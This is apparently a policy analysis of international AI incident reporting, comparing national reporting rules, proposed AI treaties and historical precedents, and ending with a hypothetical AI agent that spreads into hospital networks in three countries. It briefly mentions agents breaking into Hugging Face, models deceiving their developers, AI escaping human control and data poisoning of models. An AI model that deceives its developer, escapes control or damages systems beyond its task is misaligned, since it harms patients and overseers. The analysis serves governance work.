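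A powerful country may gain more by weakening an international standard than by blocking it. Without a standard, other governments are free to write their own rules. A vague standard would look like regulation, and under the WTO agreement it could make stricter national rules for AI products harder to defend.

Britain could shorten part of the process by submitting a finished standard to ISO and IEC through their fast-track procedure, which skips the early drafting stages and goes almost directly to the main vote. Its national standards body would first need to turn one of the AI Security Institute's planned proposals into that standard. The United States and China could not vote the standard down without support from several other countries. It would still be voluntary in those two countries unless their own laws, customers or insurers required it.

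## Proposed AI incident agreements and the reporting duties they need

A government can warn other countries about an AI incident only if it knows about it, and the developer will often know first. The governments that promised after Chernobyl to report nuclear accidents already ran or licensed the reactors. Most leading AI developers are private companies, and few governments license them. An international warning system would therefore depend on national laws that require companies to report incidents. Existing laws differ on which incidents companies must report, to whom and how soon.

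### What companies must report at home

The main rules so far come from the European Union, two American states and China. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) see these governments moving toward similar safety plans for the most capable models. The governments' reporting rules, however, still differ widely.

| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
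|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms |
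| California, Senate Bill 53 | Death or injury after a loss of control or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | State emergency office; police or another suitable authority if lives are in danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents involving large developers' models | State authorities | 72 hours |
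| China, cybersecurity incident rules | More serious incidents on a company's network | Provincial internet regulator; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason to delay a report. The separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will matter little until December 2027, when the postponed rules for those systems begin to apply.

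China put AI security in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September a technical committee issued guidance on emergencies at generative AI services. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and advises companies on how to prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from them. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures, and they recommend mandatory tests for catastrophic risks.

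China's cybersecurity rules set some of the shortest reporting deadlines, but they mainly cover incidents on a company's own network. If a Chinese developer's AI agent damaged a foreign hospital's network while the developer's own systems kept running, the developer might not have to report it.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have created only voluntary reporting, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A December 2025 executive order opposed state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that the federal government generally cannot override such laws without an act of Congress.

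The OECD's common reporting framework could make reports from different countries easier to compare. Its criteria cover the date and severity of the incident, the people and economic sector affected, and the data, model and task involved. But it sets no deadline for reporting, and countries that adopted it would still have to decide which companies must use it and which governments would see the reports.

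### What a government could pass on

The Hugging Face break-in shows how an incident could fall outside these rules. It caused no known deaths or injuries and no catastrophic damage, so under California's law OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company. The law also requires that the deception make a catastrophe materially more likely, and it excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out.

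The break-in might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. The code's reporting deadline starts when a developer learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had five days from 20 July to report it. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then.

The agency that receives a prompt report might also not pass it on. California may share reports with the federal government but does not have to. The federal government, which runs the American end of the alert channel with China, could therefore miss an incident that a company had properly reported to California. None of the rules in the table gives a foreign government outside the EU a right to a warning when an AI agent has entered its systems.

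A treaty would therefore have to require companies to report incidents to their own governments, and governments to report them to each other. The company's deadline would have to be short, because a government cannot reliably warn others within hours if the company has 15 days to report.

### A draft treaty run by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially better than people at every mental task, and they fear that it would lead to human extinction.

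The draft would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that some models had already passed by 2025. Training with more than 10²² calculations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would have to use a monitored facility to house any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

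Any country could join the treaty, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and each council member could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. The two governments could also amend the treaty without a vote by the other parties, whereas the five permanent members of the Security Council cannot amend the UN Charter on their own.

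Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that a small council could act quickly. The arrangement would also let either country protect itself. If other parties suspected a secret training run in the United States, they could request a challenge inspection, and the United States would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States could block it.

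The proposal models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the Convention's voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. A council with only two members would have to expand before it could use that rule.

The American veto would probably also stop the council from finding a violation or calling for sanctions. The draft therefore allows any party to act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" range from computer sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, a government should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The Executive Council would review the action only afterwards.

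China could thus respond to an American violation without American consent, but an attack on an American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence against armed attack, but training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to act before an imminent attack, but applying it to a training run would be a very broad reading of that right. Even if the parties promised not to treat such strikes as aggression, the Charter's ban on force would prevail over their promise.

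The draft's commentary adds that the Executive Council could take its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council. But the United States or China could block binding measures by veto in the Security Council, as well as in the Executive Council.

A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. Governments could then respond to a withdrawal without a vote in any council, though few would want a rival to control their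 computers in this way.

The treaty would probably not prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in. It limits new training, chips and some research, but it largely lets people keep using existing models, which could still power harmful agents.

The steps proposed for the period before a full treaty are more relevant to incidents. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later they would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. The two countries' 2026 alert channel resembles one of these steps.

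### An agreement that ends after five years

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar limit on training and considers how that limit should end. He assumes that NATO's members and China have joined and that no party can switch off another's data centres. In his proposal, the agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. Those conditions must address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

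The parties would then have to agree on the conditions. If they could not, they could either agree to extend the limit for two years or let it end. A major power that disliked the limit could therefore end it by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. Under the MIRI draft, the same refusal would leave the limit in place, because that treaty has no end date. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties could be enough, but this would help only if the objecting power was outside the group.

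He expects countries to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Possible responses to a violation include sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Russia or another permanent member could again veto action there, and Russia is not among the countries he assumes will join.

The proposal also lets a party leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to compete. Developers have built a leading data centre in about four months, so the parties could respond before the newcomer got ahead. In a study of 86 international agreements, roughly 70 per cent had longer notice periods.

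A four-month withdrawal period may suit a treaty limiting training, but it would be risky in a treaty on incidents because a government accused of hiding one could leave before investigators had finished. ICAO's first report on Flight 007 took about three months, but the OPCW's findings on Syria took years. An incident treaty could keep a departing state answerable for events before it left, as the European Convention on Human Rights does.

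The parties could also leave out a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that lacks one unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke would prefer no clause if no country outside the treaty could develop advanced AI. However, governments may refuse to join a treaty they cannot leave.

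He also considers raising the limit after a period without AI incidents. He thinks such a period is weak evidence of safety and warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. The rule would also give governments that want the limit raised a reason to hide incidents.

### A UN platform for AI safety

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, proposes a much broader system, open to all UN members, in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the study. Under the proposal, the General Assembly would authorise a platform to coordinate AI policy, set standards and oversee compliance. Later treaties could gradually add binding duties.

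The study takes inspections and early notification of accidents from nuclear safety, and common standards and accident investigations from aviation and shipping. It also points to the World Health Organization's emergency committees as a model for rapid responses. Companies and research institutions would have to carry out standard risk assessments and share information, which could help close the reporting gap. The study also proposes joint tests of advanced models and regular reviews of whether countries keep their commitments.

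No permanent member could veto the platform's creation in the General Assembly, but any power to bind states would have to come from the later treaties, which would also determine any right to withdraw. The study also favours decisions by consensus, so a major power could still block action. The proposed penalty for breaking the rules is damage to a country's reputation.

In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend dangerous research, restrict money and technology, or stop the use of a system. The study does not settle who could order these steps. If a country refused to take them and had not accepted another body's authority in advance, the platform would have to rely on the Security Council, and a veto would be most likely in these cases.

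The platform would also need a way to select the incidents that deserve an international response. The World Internet Conference cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor based on news reports, so greater press coverage probably explains part of the increase. Under the study's proposal, experts would handle routine risks and national leaders would handle the gravest ones. The study does not define a threshold at which a government must warn others.

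### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with the power to inspect developers. The UN's advisory body on AI considered a new agency in its 2024 final report but did not recommend one at that stage. Such proposals often don't specify voting rules, so the IAEA's rules are the best guide to how an agency might work.

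The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can make most decisions by a simple majority, and no country has a veto. Inspectors check nuclear material under agreements with individual countries. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the agency's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own assistance and suspend a country's membership rights, but only the Security Council can impose wider compulsory sanctions. A country can leave the agency by giving written notice.

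These reports have led to sanctions only when the permanent members allowed them. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria over a suspected secret reactor. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. An AI agency with the same rules could investigate and accuse the United States or China, but either country could veto the penalties.

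Another weakness of the nuclear model for AI is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers are also the Security Council's five permanent members, and they accept inspections voluntarily at selected sites. An AI treaty that copied this division would exempt the two countries with the leading developers.

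### Can anyone verify an AI agreement?

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could verify a limit on training because it requires thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. Under their plan, governments would search for existing chips, track new ones and, at first, give inspectors continuous physical access, because remote checks are not yet reliable enough. The plan is fairly persuasive for large data centres.

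Monitoring chips would become less effective as training methods improved. By one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need about 0.4 per cent of the original amount. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

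For this reason the draft also bans research on more efficient methods, though this ban is much harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They propose that officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary hardware might still go unnoticed.

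An agreement limited to incidents would not require monitoring every researcher or chip. Investigators could start from the victim's network, but they would still need the developer's logs, which they could not get by counting chips.

### Too early, too costly or too small?

Another objection is that governments would write rules before they understand the danger. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that waiting would let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. They admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, so they propose building up to it in stages. The objection about writing rules too early is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, because a government can report an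 incident without predicting how future systems will behave.

The MIRI draft would also hold back useful technology, possibly for decades. The draft accepts this delay but would exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. It argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the limits. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably find a long halt excessive. Finke would limit the delay by giving the agreement an early end date. Reporting duties would burden developers much less, and some developers already have them under EU and state law.

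Critics also say that an agreement would be useless without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues largely agree when it comes to limits on training. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others did not, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. They expect American and Chinese influence, backed by controls on chip exports, to bring most other countries into the agreement.

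Incident reporting could begin with fewer countries. The EU's reporting duties already apply to American companies that offer the most capable models in Europe, and the EU could agree to share urgent reports with Britain, Australia and other partners. The American government could not veto that arrangement. But it would cover only companies that wanted to sell in Europe, and the United States would have no duty to share what it knew.

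## When these routes worked, when they failed, and an AI incident worked through

After a veto, other international bodies have often made a first decision within days. Making a new rule binding has usually taken much longer, and the state that cast the veto has seldom complied. Times in the table run from the veto or, if there was none, from the incident or the failed negotiation. For COVID-19 they run from January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency, and for autonomous weapons from 2014, when talks began.

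| Case | Veto or other block | Forum and voting rule | Time to first decision | Time to binding force | Who was bound | Did the source or blocking state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Soviet veto | General Assembly, two thirds | 63 days | Never | Nobody | No, China fought on |
| Suez, 1956 | British and French vetoes | General Assembly, two thirds | 3 days | Never | Nobody | Britain and France left within two months |
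| Hungary, 1956 | Soviet veto | General Assembly, two thirds | Same day | Never | Nobody | No |
| Flight 007, 1983 | Soviet veto | ICAO Council, majority; ICAO Assembly, two thirds | 4 days (inquiry); 8 months (text) | 15 years | States that ratified | Refused the inquiry, ratified the text in 1990 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | None | IAEA, consensus | 25 days (drafting); 5 months (texts) | 6 months | States that consented | Yes, signed on the first day |
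| Landmines, 1996 | Consensus rule | Ottawa process, two thirds if needed | 16 months (text) | 2 years 10 months | States that joined | United States, Russia and China stayed out |
| Ship security, 2001 | None | IMO, two thirds, then tacit acceptance | 2 months (review); 15 months (text) | 2 years 10 months | Parties that did not object | No major power resisted |
| Reactor safety after Fukushima, 2011 | American and Russian opposition | Treaty conference, consensus in practice | 3 years 11 months (declaration) | Never | Nobody | Accepted only the declaration |
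| Arms trade, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria objected | General Assembly vote | 5 days (text) | 21 months | States that joined | The three objectors stayed out |
| Flight MH17, 2014 | Russian veto | ICAO Council, majority; Strasbourg judges | Nearly 10 years | On judgment in Strasbourg; ICAO's order is suspended | Russia | No |
| Syria, 2017 | Russian vetoes | Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, two thirds | 7 months | At once | OPCW staff, who had to investigate | Not until Assad fell |
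| COVID-19, 2020 | None | WHO, consensus, then tacit acceptance | 4 years 4 months (text) | 5 years 8 months | Parties that did not reject | The United States rejected the rules |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russian veto | General Assembly, two thirds | 5 days | Never | Nobody | No |
| Autonomous weapons, 2014 | Consensus rule | Parties to the CCW, consensus | 12 years (mandate for more talks) | Never | Nobody | Russia and the United States still resist |

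The quickest decisions came from bodies that were already sitting or could meet at short notice. How long an agreement then took to become binding depended heavily on the rules governments had chosen for its entry into force. The nuclear notification convention needed the consent of three states, while the airliner amendment, Article 3 bis, needed 102. The Soviet Union accepted both, so Soviet hostility does not explain the difference in timing.

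Seven of the cases involved a veto. Suez was the only one in which the states concerned soon did what the other forum had asked, probably mainly because of American financial pressure.

### Six conditions and the cases that lacked them

An existing body with a mandate saves the most time at the start. ICAO could order an inquiry into Flight 007 four days after the veto because its members had already elected a council with the power to investigate. Supporters of the landmine ban had no such body once they left the CCW, yet they finished a treaty in 16 months. They were writing a rule, so they did not have to establish who had done what. If governments had to create an investigating body after an AI incident, they would first have to agree on its staff, money and powers, and evidence might disappear in the meantime.

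Clear attribution matters more for penalties than for new rules. Governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 spread naturally from animals or came from a laboratory, and the dispute made cooperation between the United States and China harder. But WHO members adopted new rules on health emergencies in 2024 and a separate pandemic agreement in 2025. After Flight 007, governments banned the use of weapons against civil aircraft more than eight years before they received the flight recorders.

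Harm that crosses borders gives other governments a direct interest in a rule. The Three Mile Island accident did almost no harm abroad and led to no treaty. Landmines also mostly injure people in the country where they are laid, but 122 states signed the ban because, after years of campaigning, public sympathy took the place of direct self-interest.

The contrast between the Chernobyl treaties and the failed amendment on reactor safety suggests that a modest duty makes it easier for the source state to join. But other states can make a rule without that state. Supporters of the landmine ban refused to weaken their text for the United States and still got a strong treaty.

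Governments can use a moment of agreement more easily when a treaty text is ready. Because its text was finished, the Arms Trade Treaty could go straight to a vote in the General Assembly. A large majority of UN members also supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that treaty has no finished text.

The last condition is a penalty for staying out, which the ship security code imposed and the WHO's amendments did not. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every UN member eventually joined. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), which argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, cites the protocol as proof that governments can sometimes act swiftly. It helped that negotiators had already built a legal framework and that manufacturers were developing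 substitutes.

None of the six conditions is essential for making a rule. But to bring in a reluctant source state, other states need to ask little of it or make staying out harmful to its interests. The second is much harder when the source state is the United States or China.

### Policy windows and warning shots

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a widely used account of why some crises change policy and others do not. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that, in his account, three things must come together during a short "window of opportunity", which usually closes before anyone uses it. People must pay attention to a problem, somebody must have a workable solution, and policymakers must have both the motive and the chance to adopt it.

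Attention can shift in days, but a solution usually takes years of revision before it is affordable and acceptable to the people who must approve it. Its supporters therefore have to prepare it before the crisis. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution exists. France had one in 1983 because it could reuse the ban on attacking airliners that it had proposed ten years earlier.

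Kingdon studied the American federal government, where one legislature and one president can complete a policy change. A treaty needs similar conditions in many countries, and those conditions have to last through ratification, which they did not do for Article 3 bis. Kingdon's account is also easier to apply after an event than before it, because when no treaty follows a disaster, an analyst can nearly always find something that was missing.

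One risk of preparing solutions in advance is that, after a disaster, people will promote policies they already wanted, whether or not those policies address its cause. Birkland describes this risk in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* and finds that governments often change policy before an investigation or in ways unrelated to its findings. The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 had a better result, leading NASA to inspect heat shields more closely and reduce the danger from falling foam.

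AI governance could easily repeat this mistake, since some of the most detailed proposals limit the training of new models but mostly don't restrict existing ones. A text on keeping logs, isolating agents and warning victims would fit the Hugging Face break-in better, and governments could prepare it now.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a "warning shot", an incident that does limited harm but alerts governments to a greater danger, might not produce the cooperation that many people who work on AI policy expect. In its mathematical model of the race to build highly capable AI, a competitor compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster would harm both competitors equally. A warning shot may make them expect a worse disaster, but this lowers both payoffs by the same amount and leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

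A warning shot could even speed up the race if each competitor trusted itself more than its rival to avoid disaster. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it leads to measures that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm or an agreement to share exceptional profits.

The result depends on the assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster hurts both sides equally. The second assumption is doubtful for smaller incidents, since a company whose agent shuts down hospitals would probably lose more customers than its rivals. The model is also about the decision to race, which a duty to report incidents would change little. The model is therefore a stronger argument against expecting a halt to AI development than against expecting a warning treaty.

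### When changing forum changes the result

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, study states and institutions that use one international body to challenge the rules or practices of another. Some move to an existing body, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting. Others create a new one, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Challengers first need a realistic alternative. If they have one, the body they are challenging will normally adapt to keep its authority, unless it does not believe the threat or a powerful member blocks the change.

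By this definition, the General Assembly's votes after vetoes are not contested multilateralism, because the Assembly and the Security Council belong to the same organisation. This helps explain why those votes changed so little. The Assembly could criticise a permanent member but offered no separate set of binding rules.

A European court made the Security Council change its procedure. The Council required states to freeze the assets of people it linked to Al-Qaida, but gave those people no proper hearing. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national on the list, sued in 2001, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU law that froze his assets. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. From 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name took effect unless the Council's sanctions committee overruled it by consensus. By 2013, 26 people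 had come off the list through this process and only three requests had failed.

The Council gave way because it needed European governments to carry out its sanctions. A challenge to the United States over AI would have less leverage, since the American government can leave its companies unregulated without Europe's help. Pressure on the companies themselves is more promising because they need European customers.

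Powerful states also change forums when existing rules prevent them from acting. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a vessel carrying North Korean missiles but had to release it, because the law of the sea gave no grounds for seizing the cargo. In May 2003 the United States announced the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partner countries. It is an informal network, but participants sign agreements that make it easier to board ships under one another's flags. By November 2012 it had more than 100 participants, though not China. Pairs of governments could similarly agree to share AI developers' records after an incident, without waiting for a global treaty.

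Morse and Keohane suggest that crises and unanimity rules make such challenges more likely, but they did not test this. They studied only cases in which a challenge took place, so their work cannot show how often dissatisfied governments had no alternative or gave up.

### Why the successes look more common than they are

The same selection bias affects most lessons from disasters. People remember Chernobyl and ozone depletion partly because they led to agreements. Diplomatic historians write less about disasters that changed no law, so a list of famous cases makes treaties look like the usual response.

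WHO members strengthened their binding health rules within two years of the 2003 SARS outbreak. They adopted no new binding rules after the Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014, although it was much deadlier and the same organisation was available.

The WannaCry attack, the closest parallel to an AI attack on hospitals, also produced no treaty of its own. In May 2017 the malicious program spread to about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. By December, Britain and the United States had blamed North Korea, but no body had a mandate to respond and no treaty text was ready.

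Research beyond the famous cases also suggests caution. Galanis et al. (2026) cite recent studies finding that disasters often have small or insignificant effects on policies to limit climate change. Public concern may rise, but governments must spend money and attention on rebuilding. A duty to report AI incidents would cost far less than cutting emissions, so governments might be more likely to adopt one after an incident.

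Dropped Council drafts and private settlements also leave little record. The fourteen cases in the table can therefore show what is possible and how long it took, but their success rate doesn't indicate the odds for AI.

### An AI agent disrupts hospitals in three countries

Suppose an American company's AI agent, which a customer uses to maintain software, spreads into hospital networks in Germany, Australia and Brazil. Doctors lose access to patient records for six days, and several patients die. The company says hackers caused the damage. The United States vetoes a draft Security Council resolution that would order it to preserve the company's records and admit investigators. The periods below start at the veto and assume the laws in force in December 2026.

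**In the first week**, the three national governments would have the most useful powers. They could order public hospitals to disconnect the agent, copy their network records and suspend their contracts with the supplier. The hospitals would have to comply, and the contracts might oblige the supplier to help. Australia and Brazil could also ask the British AI Security Institute to examine the traces.

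The shortest reporting deadline in the European Union's code of practice is two days, as Zhang and colleagues note, but the two-day period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company that blamed hackers could argue that the period had not started, so the dispute over the cause could delay the first report.

Meanwhile, the General Assembly could vote in an emergency session within three to five days, as it did over Suez and Ukraine. It could ask the United States to preserve the logs and ask the Secretary-General to assemble experts, but its resolution would not bind the American government or the company.

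The necessary two-thirds majority would not be certain, since a general text on AI fell short of two-thirds in an Assembly committee in November 2026. A text responding to deaths in three countries would probably win more support, though some governments might abstain until they knew the cause.

**By six months**, the experts could have published a report. ICAO's first inquiry into Flight 007 took three months, and the committee on Hungary reported about five months after the Assembly appointed it. Both worked without full access to the evidence. The experts might establish from hospital records which systems the agent entered and in what order. Without the developer's logs, they would be less likely to learn who had instructed it or why its safeguards had failed.

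Some useful evidence might come from outside the company. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) discusses a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that planted false stories for AI models to learn. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the network, and even complete access to the developers' data would not have revealed it. If hackers really had taken over the hospital agent, intelligence agencies might identify them before the company did.

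The European Commission could also restrict the company's model by this point. Its decision would bind the company throughout the EU but would not protect hospitals in Australia or Brazil. The patients' relatives could sue in the United States, where a judge could order the company to preserve and disclose its records. This could give them some of the evidence that the American veto had denied them, unless the government intervened to protect secrets.

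The three governments might try to move as fast as states did after Chernobyl, when a treaty took effect six months after the accident. They could require only three ratifications and start from the OECD's reporting framework. But the experts in 1986 had existing guidelines and an agency to host them, so a year seems more realistic for AI. The new treaty would oblige its members to warn one another, but it would not bind the United States, where the agent came from.

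**Within two years**, a broader treaty could be in force if governments had a nearly finished text when the incident happened. The Arms Trade Treaty took 21 months to enter into force after the vote that adopted it. The landmine ban, which started with no text, took two years and ten months. The treaty would bind the states that joined, and they could require foreign developers to keep logs and report incidents as a condition of selling to them.

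An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on whether governments must supervise AI developers might still be a few months away, since the opinion on climate change took about 28 months. A register of the hospitals' losses could be open well before then, as Ukraine's was set up six months after the Assembly recommended it. The American government would still have no new duty unless it had accepted one.

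### Changing one fact at a time

*Designing escalation criteria* tests its rules for international action by changing details of ten incidents, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer shared its data. The same method shows which facts matter most in the hospital case.

**The company accepts responsibility.** If the company admitted on the first day that its agent had caused the failure and published its logs, the EU's reporting deadlines would clearly apply, the experts could finish sooner, and the victims would have a stronger claim for compensation. The American government's position would change much less. The Soviet Union vetoed the Council's response to Flight 007 six days after admitting that it had stopped the plane.

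Governments could agree that the agent did the damage and still argue about who was to blame. Finke points out that it may be unclear whether to attribute harm to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. He cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If a criminal in a fourth country had misused the hospital agent, the three governments would have to decide whether to pursue that country, the United States or both.

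**The United States warns the other governments.** Suppose the company still disputes the cause, but American officials tell all three governments about the agent within hours. The hospitals could disconnect it before it spread further, which might save more lives than any later inquiry. Officials would not need to know the cause before giving the warning. The nuclear notification convention, for example, lets a government report an assumed cause and update it later.

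A government willing to give warning would have less reason to veto a mild resolution. It might also accept a treaty requiring such warnings, as the Soviet Union did in 1986. But the United States could still be slow to consent, since it ratified the nuclear convention only in 1988. It could extend its alert arrangement with China to other countries much sooner, though only as a political promise that a later administration could drop.

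**The agent disrupts air traffic control.** If the same agent disabled air traffic systems instead of hospitals, the three countries could go to ICAO. Its council could order an inquiry within days despite American opposition, as it did despite Soviet opposition after Flight 007. The United States could still withhold the company's logs.

ICAO could also change its technical rules without a new treaty. After Flight 007, ICAO took until 1986 to amend its rules on intercepting aircraft, so new rules on AI in air traffic control might be ready in two to three years, though the United States could opt out of them. The three governments could bring a claim if they believed the United States had broken the Chicago Convention, but the claim over MH17 took more than three years to decide.

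Of the three changes, only aviation would give the victims a forum with authority over the American government from the first day. That authority would be limited to air navigation safety. ICAO could tell governments to keep untested AI agents out of their air traffic systems, but it could not regulate how a company tests an agent intended for hospitals.
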